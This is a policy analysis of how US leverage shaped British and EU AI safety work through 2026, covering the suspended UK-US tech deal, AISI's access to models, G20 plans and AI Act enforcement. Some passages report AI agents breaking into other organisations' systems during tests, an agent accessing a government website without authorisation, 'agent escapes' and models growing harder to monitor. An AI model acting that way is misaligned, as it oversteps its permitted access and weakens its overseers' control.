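Twice within ten months, the United States withheld something from Britain that mattered for AI safety. In December 2025 it suspended a technology deal that included joint work between the two countries' testing institutes, and said that Britain had to make progress on trade first. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked two American developers to keep new models from AISI, Britain's institute, until American officials had tested them. It doesn't seem to have wanted anything from Britain in return. The suspension explicitly linked the deal to trade, while the second case was more like the export controls of June 2026, which cut off allies with no demand attached. Throughout this period, British companies could usually buy American chips without a licence.

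### The deal and its condition

President Trump and Keir Starmer, then Britain's prime minister, signed the Technology Prosperity Deal on 18 September 2025, during Trump's state visit. It covers AI, nuclear energy and quantum technology. American companies announced £31 billion of investment in Britain alongside it, including £22 billion from Microsoft and £5 billion from Google, according to TechRepublic's *US Puts £31B Tech Deal With UK on Hold* (2025).

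The deal's text, the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding between the Government of the United States of America* and its British counterpart, creates no legal obligations and commits neither side to spend money. BritishAmerican Business, a transatlantic business group, counts 27 commitments in its analysis *The US UK Technology Prosperity Deal*, eight of them on AI. The two governments intended to run joint research programmes in fields such as medicine and fusion, develop AI for space missions, train workers and promote "pro-innovation" AI policy. They also planned to promote exports of American and British chips, data centres and models.

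Under one of the eight clauses, CAISI and AISI were to work towards best practice in measuring models and setting standards, improve their understanding of the most advanced models, and exchange staff. The White House's *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom* (2025) says the deal "strengthens and refocuses" their partnership. The new focus was to "promote secure AI innovation", and the word "safety" appears only in the part on nuclear energy. The clause does not oblige the institutes to test any model or give AISI access to unreleased ones.

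The deal was to take effect "alongside substantive progress" on the Economic Prosperity Deal, a trade agreement the two governments had reached in May 2025. Britain thus accepted in writing that closer work between the two institutes might have to wait for a settlement over tariffs and food.

### What Washington wanted

Washington stopped implementing the deal in the second week of December 2025. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, then announced on X that Britain had to make "substantial progress" in the trade talks before the deal could resume, according to TRT World's *UK seeks swift talks after US pauses tech cooperation deal*. The New York Times reported that the administration objected to Britain's digital services tax and food safety rules, and the Financial Times mentioned rules on industrial goods. Fattahi (2025), in *US-UK Tech Prosperity Deal*, adds the Online Safety Act,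 which regulates content on internet platforms.

| American complaint | British rule | British response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Digital services tax | 2 per cent of what large search engines, social networks and online marketplaces earn from British users, about £800 million a year | Kept the tax; said in August 2026 that it would discuss it |
| Food standards | Bans on chlorinated poultry and hormone-treated beef | Kept the bans; had already agreed to admit 13,000 tonnes of hormone-free beef a year |
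| Online safety | Fines of up to 10 per cent of a platform's worldwide revenue | Kept the Act; promised to review parts of the regime |

None of the reported demands was for safety cooperation. The closest was the complaint about online safety, but Washington wanted looser rules. Fattahi reports that American officials worried that the chatbot restrictions Britain had proposed that month might constrain American AI companies.

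Britain had agreed to the beef quota seven months earlier, so the quota cannot be credited to the suspension. British officials played down the suspension. TechRepublic quoted one unnamed official as calling it "the usual bit of hardball negotiations by the Americans".

Washington had shown its threat was credible by carrying it out, but the suspension did Britain little harm. Fattahi expected some of the investments, such as Microsoft's supercomputer and Google's data centre at Waltham Cross, to go ahead anyway, because they rested on separate commercial agreements. Scrapping the tax would have cost the Treasury about £800 million a year, and accepting American food standards would probably have been unpopular. In the threat model, L (the partner's loss from a cut-off) was smaller than C (the cost of complying), so it made sense for Britain to refuse.

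Holding back the partnership between AISI and CAISI added very little to the pressure on the UK, because AISI would have gained from working more closely with CAISI but does not set taxes or food standards.

Britain moved slightly on its digital services tax only after Trump made a larger threat. *The UK tax that makes President Trump furious* (Lacey, 2026), an article for the campaign group Tax Justice UK, dates his threat of "a big tariff" on Britain to April 2026. In June he threatened a 100 per cent tariff on any country with such a tax. *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat* (Ventura, 2026) reports that in August the Trump administration warned that this was "not a bluff", and Andy Burnham's new British government signalled that it might reconsider the tax. It did not promise to scrap the tax. *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of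 Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026) cites a Politico report that "a global solution" would replace the tax once in place.

The nuclear part of the deal restarted first. Varun Chandra, Starmer's trade envoy, and Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, agreed to the restart at Davos in January 2026, according to Liberal.gr's *Financial Times*, a Greek summary of that newspaper's reporting. A Russian summary of the same report, РИА Новости's *СМИ* (2026), adds that the parts on AI and quantum computing were stalled. Neither summary mentions a new British concession.

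Nuclear companies in both countries had business waiting. The British energy company Centrica planned to build reactors with the American firm X-energy, and Rolls-Royce had applied for American approval of its own small reactors. Delaying nuclear cooperation would have cost American firms sales, so Washington had less reason to hold it up than to hold up joint AI research.

By late October 2026, Kirkwood still described the deal's revival as partial. Talks on the tax and on online safety had stalled, and companies had abandoned some of the promised investments.

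### Joint testing after the suspension

The suspension does not appear to have stopped the two institutes from working together. The US Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety* describes their separate 2024 agreement as covering joint tests, shared information and staff exchanges. The 2025 deal explicitly left existing agreements unchanged. In July 2026 the institutes published their joint assessment of Kimi K3, although nobody had reported progress on the AI part of the 2025 deal.

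Fattahi predicted something like this in December 2025, arguing that safety cooperation would survive the suspension but lose the structure meant to deepen it. Britain's loss is hard to measure because it consists of work that never began. For instance, ministers planned to form a working group within six months of the deal taking effect, and the suspension delayed that indefinitely. The institutes may also have exchanged fewer staff than they otherwise would have.

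Britain could also make agreements directly with developers. On 11 December 2025, just as Washington was halting the deal, the UK government published its *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025), an agreement on AI opportunities and security with Google's London-based AI laboratory. The trade dispute evidently did not stop an American-owned company from signing. But such agreements are voluntary, and Washington can ask a company not to share a model under them.

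### Mythos 5.1 and the reported request

When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, it said the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that it was working with the US government to give others access, including international partners. AISI was left out. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* quotes a letter in which the institute wrote that Anthropic had been clear that no organisation outside the United States had access.

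*White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), published by Politico on 24 September 2026, reported a wider policy, under which the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. An unnamed administration official said that Washington wanted to secure its own systems before partners received the models. The official said the request was justified "because they're American companies" and that the policy had applied to every new frontier model.

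A day later an unnamed British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment, and the White House did not reply.

On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed the decision. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), Reuters' account of that report in the Straits Times, says representatives of Trump and the two companies did not immediately respond. The next day Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said in a speech in London that AISI was testing "the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon", a new Google model.

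| Claim | Source | On the record? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AISI did not receive Mythos 5.1 | AISI's letter | Yes |
| The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to wait for American tests | An American official and another person, to Politico; a British official, to Bloomberg | No |
| The purpose was to secure American systems first | The same American official | No |
| Washington reversed the request | The Telegraph | No American official had confirmed it when the report appeared |
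| Britain had negotiated with Washington and the developers to "retain" early access | Narayan | Yes |
| AISI is testing Gemini 4 Argon | Narayan | Yes |

The last row is weaker evidence of the reversal than it seems. The reported request went to OpenAI and Anthropic, but the only model Narayan named, Argon, belongs to Google, so AISI might have been able to test it even if the request had still been in force. Narayan said he was "very confident" that AISI would be able to test the latest models, but he did not say whether it now had Mythos 5.1. The Indian Express notes that ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access.

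The unnamed official's claim that this had always been the policy is also hard to assess, because AISI had helped test the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 before the model's release in June. American testers may have finished with Fable 5 first, in which case the policy did not stop AISI from doing useful work. Or the policy may have begun later, perhaps after the June 2026 executive order set up voluntary American reviews of new models.

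Politico described a request, and no legal order has come to light, but Anthropic had good reason to comply after the June controls. For AISI, a delay could be almost as bad as a refusal. When AISI finds a flaw before release, the developer can fix it or postpone the launch, but if the American review takes up all that time, AISI can only report flaws in a model that customers are already using.

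Washington does not seem to have been punishing Britain. According to Anthropic, no foreign organisation had Mythos 5.1, so Britain was no worse off than Japan or Germany. Washington was also prepared to cooperate closely with Britain on military uses of AI in the same week that AISI was waiting for an American model to test. On 22 September Burnham announced a new defence partnership with the United States on AI, under which a British military taskforce would work with the Department of War's AI office (The Business Times' *UK's Burnham to announce new AI defence partnership with US*).

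### Why AISI regained access

The British government prefers to credit Narayan's lobbying for the reversal. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, a Bloomberg report, says that the Telegraph also credited him. Narayan pointed to a gathering of AI developers that King Charles hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland in mid-September, which he said had brought ministers and executives together. Talks at the United Nations in New York followed. The timing fits, since the reported reversal came less than a month later. However, as the minister announcing good news, Narayan is not the most reliable judge of its cause, and no American official has publicly agreed with him.

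Alternatively, Washington may not have reversed its policy. If the policy was that American testers went first, AISI would have received each model anyway once they had finished. The Telegraph's version, in which developers may share models with AISI without waiting for Washington, would be a real change. Whether AISI starts testing the next OpenAI or Anthropic model before the Americans have finished could help show which account is right.

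AISI's work is also useful to the American government. Bloomberg describes the institute as the best-funded government body that regularly evaluates leading models, while CAISI lost two directors between April and July 2026. The two institutes had tested Kimi K3 together, and a government worried about attacks on its own computers would benefit from a second team looking for the same risks. The stated reason for the request, to secure American systems first, is a reason to keep a model away from attackers. Because AISI already handles models in confidence, excluding it added little security and deprived Washington of useful testing.

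Developers had their own reasons to want AISI back. After the June controls on Fable 5, a developer would much rather have AISI find a weakness in its safeguards before release than have an outsider find it afterwards. They also have an interest in keeping Britain's testing voluntary. Gina Neff, who runs a technology and democracy centre at Cambridge, argues that the British public would find voluntary testing hard to accept if the leading companies stopped cooperating. Her remarks appear in mitk.am's *Թրամփի պատճառով Բերնհեմի՝ արհեստական բանականության (ԱԲ) ոլորտին առնչվող ծրագրերն արդեն իսկ խաթարվել* (2026), an Armenian translation of an analysis from London. Some British politicians were already pressing Burnham to regulate American developers more strictly, and by sharing their models, the companies could weaken the case for a law requiring it.

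The evidence fits a narrow exception for one useful institute better than it fits Reuters's reading of the reversal, which is that Washington was softening towards international work on AI safety in general. Reuters's reading has some support, because the administration's new AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents. But that was a domestic rule, and Trump continued to reject calls for a coordinated global approach.

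Most plausibly, Britain asked for something that Washington could grant while giving up almost nothing, and that the developers were happy to provide. The lobbying probably mattered because it alerted people who could fix the problem. There is no report of Britain cutting a tax or making any other concession in return for access. A private promise would leave little trace, but the tax was still in place in late October.

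Nobody has published the terms of the new arrangement. When Bloomberg asked whether it would last, Narayan said that a country relying on foreign technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence" of any agreement it made.

### Canada and the call at the United Nations

In October 2026, Britain and Canada renewed a partnership on AI safety that they had first announced in May 2024. The St Kitts Nevis Observer reproduces their joint statement, which sets out three kinds of work:

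- They will develop AI security standards that both countries can recognise, and look for areas where common international standards would be useful.
- They will share more information, using the channels of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance for sensitive reports.
- Their specialists will regularly compare findings on new capabilities, risks and testing methods. They will also explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations.

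Much of this resembles the clause on CAISI and AISI in the suspended American deal, without the trade condition. The partnership gives Britain another group of skilled testers but gives neither country access to American models. If Washington again asked developers to hold back a model, AISI and its Canadian counterpart might both have to wait. The United States is also a member of the Five Eyes, which suggests the two governments were not trying to exclude it.

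Canada went further than Britain at the United Nations in September. Its prime minister, Mark Carney, signed the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, launched on 21 September. This appears to be the declaration that mitk.am attributes to Finland and Norway, which aims to keep humans in control of frontier AI and proposes global oversight. Twenty-two countries joined, including Australia, where an OpenAI agent had accessed information on a government website without authorisation. The United States and Britain did not join.

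The analysis cites a person familiar with the British government's thinking, who said Burnham's team wanted to promote international cooperation but feared that signing formal agreements now would alienate the White House. This is better evidence of American influence than anything from the 2025 Paris summit, where Britain and the United States both declined to sign the declaration but Britain said it was acting in its own national interest. It still comes from one unnamed source, who did not say what the government feared losing.

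Canada and Australia also rely on American chips and cloud companies, so that dependence cannot by itself explain why Britain stayed out. Britain may have felt more exposed because it was trying that week to recover AISI's access to unreleased models. It also faced a tariff threat over its digital tax, and it was about to take over the presidency of the G20, where it would need American support for any agreement on AI. As a would-be mediator, Britain had some reason not to sign a text that one of the parties disliked, regardless of who supplied its computers.

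Staying out also carried a risk. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who has represented Britain in UN work on AI, warned that France, Canada and the EU would push Britain out of the process if they could. She considered AISI Britain's main strength and thought weakening it would weaken Britain's claim to lead.

### Burnham's plan for the G20

Burnham told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that Britain would make AI central to its G20 presidency in 2027. *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (ABC Color, 2026) reports that he wanted countries to agree on global principles and standards to make AI development safe and give governments the transparency and access they need to prepare. His model was the G20's response to the 2008 financial crisis, when it set up small working groups to write principles that each country then put into practice.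 *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes him as presenting Britain as an "honest broker".

American support looked unlikely from the start. The day after the speech, Stan's *'Rise to this moment'* (2026) described the plan as a push for global rules that Trump rejects. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that he rejected those calls in early October, only a week after Washington announced its new AI dialogue with Beijing. A G20 agreement would have to include both countries.

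Burnham gave more detail on 30 November, when he told a committee of MPs that he wanted four principles: human control of AI, transparency about new discoveries in developers' laboratories, independent verification of how developers manage risk, and making the most of the technology's benefits. The proposed agreement, called the "Manchester Compact" after the city that will host the leaders' summit in November 2027, would also include incident reporting, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026).

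enikos.gr, a Greek news site, gives a detailed account of a Politico investigation published in early December. People inside the British government expected the work to happen in two stages. The first would produce technical standards that AI companies could largely supervise themselves, many of which are already under discussion. A formal global agreement on regulation would come later, if at all, and would probably meet resistance from the United States, China or both.

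Trump was due to hand over the G20 presidency at a summit in Miami in December. British officials did not expect a separate session on AI there and planned to raise the four principles in private. Jonathan Black, who used to negotiate at the G20 for British prime ministers, did not expect detailed discussions until 2027 and thought the outline of an agreement would take shape in the meetings up to March. Burnham had told the MPs that it "would be too late" to wait until November 2027 to agree on safeguards.

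The British government caused some of the difficulty itself. Burnham's team finished the four principles over the weekend before the hearing. An MP from his own Labour Party called the approach a mess and said neither Beijing nor Washington knew what Britain wanted from the G20. Tim Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer who chairs a parliamentary group on AI, thought the principles needed much more work.

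The Trump administration was meanwhile pursuing its own scheme, a voluntary accord that six American technology companies had signed in September. On 3 December, the companies agreed to deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that by the end of 2026, each company is to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models. By the end of January 2027, the companies are to have minimum standards for their internal controls, and will aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance.

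This helps Burnham in one respect, because companies that already pay an outside auditor for Washington could accept independent verification for the G20 at little extra cost. But standards that required nothing more would only add other governments' approval to what the companies had promised Trump. Foreign governments would gain more if they also received incident reports, or if their own testing institutes got early access, but the deadlines announced in December provide for neither.

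### Has dependence narrowed British aims?

Britain's stated aims have grown since its access became uncertain. Under Starmer it declined to sign a non-binding declaration in Paris, while Burnham is asking the world's largest economies to agree on human control and independent checks, against the known wishes of the American president. Burnham's interest grew as officials briefed him on what new models could do, and a large cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions in late November apparently added to the urgency. His decision to make AI safety the centre of his G20 presidency strongly suggests that dependence has not made Britain afraid to raise it.

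American leverage may have affected the methods that Britain is willing to use. The government avoided a formal commitment at the UN, reportedly for fear of offending Washington, and plans to start the G20 work with standards that companies largely supervise. A government worried about losing access to models might make both choices, but so might any country chairing the G20, wherever it buys its chips, because the group can't reach an agreement over American objections.

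Domestic law is a better test, because Britain can pass it without American consent. A law could require developers to give AISI their models before selling them in Britain, so AISI would no longer depend on their goodwill. But a British law could not easily overrule an American order to withhold a model, and a developer subject to both might not release the model in Britain. British businesses and public services would then lose access to it, and AISI would be unable to test it. This risk gives a dependent state a strong reason to keep its arrangements voluntary. But Britain already preferred voluntary testing when AISI had no trouble getting models, so its current policy could reflect habit as much as fear of losing access.

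EconoTimes reports that the government now plans new cybersecurity reviews and legislation. Narayan had already told developers in October that they should not release systems whose risks they could not adequately control. He also promised to reduce Britain's reliance on foreign technology through its Sovereign AI programme and a plan for AI hardware, though neither would give AISI the American models it has to test.

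## The European Union's AI Act under American pressure

The European Union relies on American chips, cloud companies and frontier models about as heavily as Britain does. But while Britain asks companies to let AISI test their models, the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires developers of the most capable models to test them and report serious incidents. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can fine developers that don't comply. President Trump's administration has campaigned against European technology laws since February 2025. By early December 2026, the EU had postponed the Act's rules for sensitive uses of AI, such as hiring, but it had kept its rules for frontier developers and begun to enforce them.

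### What frontier developers must do

Any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Heavier duties apply to models that pose "systemic risk", and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses this risk. The EU threshold is a tenth of the one in Biden's executive order, and 60,000 H100 chips would pass the EU threshold in about nine days.

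The developer of such a model must evaluate it, including by trying to make it misbehave, and reduce the dangers it finds. The developer must also protect the model against theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists the dangers that concern the Commission: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

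These duties began in August 2025. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral among the signatories. X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign.

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations, order corrections and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a developer with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion. The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the European market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

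### Speeches, tariffs and visas

Vice President Vance criticized European regulation in Paris in February 2025 without threatening a penalty. Later that month, according to Fortune (2025), Trump signed a memorandum threatening tariffs on countries whose taxes, fines or enforcement of technology rules his administration considered discriminatory against American companies. Seven members of the European Parliament then visited Washington to explain the EU's laws. One of them, Anna Cavazzini, told Axios (2025) that the administration was "fully going after the EU's tech regulation".

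In April 2025, the American mission to the EU wrote to the Commission and several European governments to object to the draft code of practice, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Nairametrics' *Trump pushes back against Europe’s new AI rules as trade tensions rise* (2025). Most later threats concerned other laws. In December 2025, the State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner, and four campaigners against online hate and disinformation from entering the United States, in a dispute over the EU's online-content law.

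In June 2026, Trump threatened a 100 per cent tariff over digital services taxes, including on EU countries planning new ones, according to Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs*. *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that members of Congress asked for a Section 301 investigation of the Digital Markets Act, which limits the market power of large platforms, and the Digital Services Act, which regulates online content. Such an investigation can lead to tariffs. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under the Digital Markets Act, Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price".

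| Date | American action | European rules in dispute | Lever |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February 2025 | Vance's speech | AI, online content and privacy | None |
| February 2025 | Trump's memorandum | Technology rules, fines and taxes | Tariffs |
| April 2025 | Letter from the US mission | AI code of practice | None reported |
| August 2025 | Joint statement on trade | Chip security and many trade rules | Tariffs, with chips tied to the security terms |
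| December 2025 | Visa bans | Online content | Entry to the United States |
| From May 2026 | Limits on access to Anthropic's Mythos models | None | Frontier models, but with no demand |
| June 2026 | Threat of a 100 per cent tariff | Digital services taxes | Tariffs |
| July 2026 | Lawmakers' request for a trade investigation | Platform competition and online content | Possible tariffs |
| July 2026 | Trump's warning after the Google fine | Platform competition | Not specified |

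Only two of these cases involved compute or models, and American officials did not publicly ask for a change to the AI Act in either one. The April 2025 letter was the most direct attack on the rules for frontier developers, and no threat was reported to have come with it.

### The chip clause in the joint statement

In the European Commission's *Joint Statement on a United States-European Union framework* (2025), the EU said it would abolish tariffs on American industrial goods, while Washington set a 15 per cent tariff on most European goods. The EU also intended to buy at least $40 billion worth of American AI chips. At the prices Woodward and Rogoyski give, $40 billion would buy eight to thirteen clusters of 100,000 chips each.

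The EU planned to adopt security requirements in line with American ones, to keep technology from leaking to "destinations of concern". Washington would "endeavour to facilitate" the chip exports once the requirements were in place. Nextgov's *US and EU agree to trade framework prioritizing secure chip sales* (2025) reports that an EU official described these requirements as a key term. The South China Morning Post took the clause as a sign that Washington still expected to control where the chips ended up, although it had dropped the AI Diffusion Rule.

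This linkage was explicit, but it concerned a security condition, and the EU seems to have given up little by agreeing to it. European data centres needed American chips anyway, and matching American safeguards against the diversion of chips to China was a smaller concession than changing a law on model testing.

The statement mentions several European laws but not the AI Act. The EU promised to soften two laws on companies' environmental and social responsibilities, to address American complaints about its deforestation regulation, and to add flexibility to its carbon border charge. It also ruled out network usage fees, which would have made large internet companies pay telecoms operators for carrying their traffic. Since the statement lists these concessions, the AI Act's absence is some evidence that negotiators did not trade away part of it, though they might have preferred to keep such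 a concession private.

Both sides also committed to address "unjustified digital trade barriers", a phrase vague enough to cover almost any technology law. In June 2026, according to mitk.am, the State Department cited the agreement's language on non-tariff barriers when it criticised EU plans to rely less on American technology. The department said the way forward on AI and chips was deregulation and cooperation.

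### What the omnibus delayed

The AI omnibus, a package of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025, postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems, which include software for recruitment, education, credit decisions and facial recognition. Member states gave their final approval in June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), weeks before the first of those rules would have applied.

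| Rule | Start date before the omnibus | Start date now |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Duties on developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems built into regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Ban on AI that makes non-consensual sexual content or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

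An employer that uses AI to sort job applications therefore gained 16 months, while the company that trained the underlying model gained nothing.

The order of events gives some support to the view that Washington caused the delay. In July 2025, European companies including Airbus and Mistral asked for a two-year pause, and the Commission publicly refused. It then agreed the trade statement with Washington in August and proposed the delay in November. As early as March 2025, lawmakers who had worked on the Act told Fortune (2025) that they feared the Commission might weaken the rules for general-purpose models under pressure from American companies and the Trump administration.

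But Europe had enough reasons of its own for a delay without any American pressure. The Czech lawyer Szabo, in the commentary *Evropský AI ACT*, attributes the delay to missing technical standards, inconsistent procedures and national authorities that were not ready to enforce the rules. Without a delay, companies would have had to guess what a regulator would later accept. Concern about competitiveness also predated Trump's second term. Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, warned in a report to the Commission in September 2024 that regulation was holding back European technology companies.

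The choice of rules to delay also fits European motives better than American pressure. Washington's letter had criticised the code for model developers, most of which are American, and a Commission mainly trying to please Washington would have started there. The delayed high-risk rules do affect American suppliers, and Nagrath (2026), in *The EU AI Act’s Costs to American Innovation*, an article for a Washington think tank, objects to what both sets of rules cost American firms. But the high-risk rules also apply to European banks, employers and manufacturers, which have far more influence in Brussels than the US mission does.

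The EU's sustainability laws followed a similar course. In February 2025, after complaints from European business, the Commission proposed scaling them back, and six months later it promised Washington changes to the same laws. American pressure probably works best when a strong European lobby already wants the same thing. Few European companies train frontier models, so the AI Act's duties on models had fewer European opponents.

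### Questions for OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission used its new powers over developers within months of gaining them. It first asked the largest companies how they used outside experts to test their models and how they monitored them after release. On 6 November 2026, it sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Both companies had disclosed that summer that their AI agents broke into other organisations' systems during tests.

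Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, wanted to know how many incidents had occurred and which had affected Europe. The companies had reported incidents to the AI Office, as the Act requires, but she said the Commission had learned of some from the press. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the questions also covered changes to the companies' safety practices and reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The requests are binding, because the Commission can fine a company that ignores one or gives a misleading answer.

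The Commission's power to punish the incidents themselves is less certain. The Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, and Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the law covers what happened. The Commission could argue that the developers failed to assess risks properly during internal research. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who expected the Commission to open formal proceedings that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent questions and was assessing the replies.

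### The wait for Mythos

The EU had been asking for access to Mythos, Anthropic's restricted cybersecurity model, since the company announced Project Glasswing in April 2026. Commission officials wanted to use it to look for flaws in the networks of the EU and of European banks, technology companies and critical infrastructure. In May, TechRadar's *EU to talk with Anthropic over access to Mythos AI Model*, citing Bloomberg, reported that the White House had rejected on security grounds Anthropic's plan to give the model to several dozen more organisations. The Commission sent officials to San Francisco to negotiate with the company.

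Anthropic offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to Mythos in late May. They then had to settle how much Anthropic could see of the European systems on which the agency used the model, according to Mediafax's *Anthropic oferă UE acces la Mythos*. The June export controls further complicated the talks. By the time the controls ended, the EU had access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber but was still waiting for Mythos.

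A Commission delegation was in Washington that week to plan a regular dialogue on technology. Andrew Puzder, the American ambassador to the EU, had said in March that the dialogue should cover European technology rules. On 1 July, Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, welcomed talks on frontier models, chip supply chains and cybersecurity but drew "one clear line": "our sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation" (Axios, *Trump puts allies on notice*, 2026).

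This was untrue of EU policy in general, since the Commission had put several laws into the 2025 trade statement, but it was fairly accurate about the AI Act's duties for models. The Commission's enforcement powers began a month later as planned, and ENISA still received Mythos 5 in September. Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reports that the agency did not get the newer Mythos 5.1.

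Britain did not get Mythos 5.1 at first either, although it had no comparable law and had worked closely with American testers. If Washington had been withholding models to punish the AI Act, Britain should have had better access than the EU. Britain's AISI did test the original Mythos before its release, months before ENISA received any version, but AISI's experience in testing frontier models is a more likely reason for that early access than Britain's lighter regulation.

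The EU is also working on its own framework for pre-release testing and trusted-partner access, which it is discussing with the rest of the G7. Virkkunen described this work in Axios' *EU tech chief* (2026), an interview at a G20 innovation meeting where American officials urged other countries not to copy European regulation. By then, Washington had its own voluntary review, which could give officials access to a model for up to 30 days before its release, and the American objection was increasingly to binding law rather than to testing.

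### Why Washington's leverage was limited

A complete cut-off of American chips and cloud services would do enormous damage in Europe, so L (the partner's loss) in the threat model is very large. K (the supplier's loss from carrying out the threat) is also very large. The American companies that dominate Europe's cloud market would lose customers there, and *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026), by the Berlin think tank GPPi, notes that leading AI developers have a growing financial need to sell abroad. BusinessEurope and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) value the whole commercial relationship at $9.8 trillion. European officials had little reason to believe that Washington would risk all this over duties that OpenAI and Anthropic had already signed a code to meet.

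A smaller threat would be more credible, but the EU could also withstand it more easily. Washington can hold back one model with little harm to itself, but the EU then loses some useful cyber work for a few months, which is too small a loss to justify changing a law. The omnibus took about seven months from proposal to final approval, even with strong support from European industry. The June export controls ended long before the EU could have amended any law in response.

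Tariffs suit these disputes better than chip export restrictions do. Washington can tax European cars without reducing Nvidia's orders, and it collects revenue while the dispute lasts. In November 2026, it proposed a new 15 per cent tariff on EU imports, the same rate as in the 2025 statement, according to inSüdthüringen's *Zollkonflikt*. The EU said it had kept its side of that bargain. A partner that expects to pay a tariff whatever it does has less reason to give up a law to avoid one.

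The EU can also threaten to close its market. The AI Act binds any developer whose models reach users in the EU, wherever the company is based, so a developer that rejects the rules has to give up European customers. But Europeans would suffer too if the Commission ordered a leading model off the market. Fines are a more credible threat, because a company can pay one and keep selling.

Market access gives the EU less leverage over a model that the developer does not want to sell there. Anthropic initially gave Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, so the Act probably gave the AI Office no way to demand a copy for testing. The EU had more leverage over Mythos 5, because it shares an underlying model with Fable 5, which Anthropic sold to the public. The Act may therefore be weakest for models that developers consider too dangerous for general release.

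Giving way to Washington would probably also lose European politicians votes, though the best evidence for this comes from other politicians. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Axel Voss, a German conservative and an ally of Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, complained in autumn 2026 that enforcement of the AI Act was not "on the level" he wanted. If von der Leyen dropped the model duties under American pressure, she would face that complaint from her own side as well as from the left. She also has reason to resist because American threats are frequent, and on Drezner's theory a concession now could weaken the EU in the next dispute.

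In June 2026, the Commission proposed measures, including more European data centres and chip production, to reduce dependence on American cloud and AI companies. Virkkunen said Europe wanted to avoid "risky dependencies on single dominant suppliers", according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). The plan would also let governments exclude American companies from the most sensitive public contracts. The plan will take years to reduce L by much, so it cannot explain why the EU kept its model duties in 2025 and 2026.

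GPPi expects American governments to use access to advanced technology as both a reward and a threat as long as American developers stay ahead. It suggests that Washington could require countries that want restricted technology to buy the rest of their AI systems from American companies too. The EU would find this demand harder to refuse than a demand to repeal the AI Act, because individual governments could agree to buy American systems without changing European law.

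### Has Europe already yielded?

Critics argue that the Commission kept the law but gave up much of its effect. By early December 2026, the Commission had announced no fines under the Act's rules for AI models and confirmed no formal proceedings. According to Uuk's summary of a New York Times report, the Act had turned from a blueprint into a cautionary tale, slowed by fears about competitiveness and a lack of staff and money. Von der Leyen and her commissioners had yet to decide whether to strengthen regulation, partly because of the possible geopolitical repercussions.

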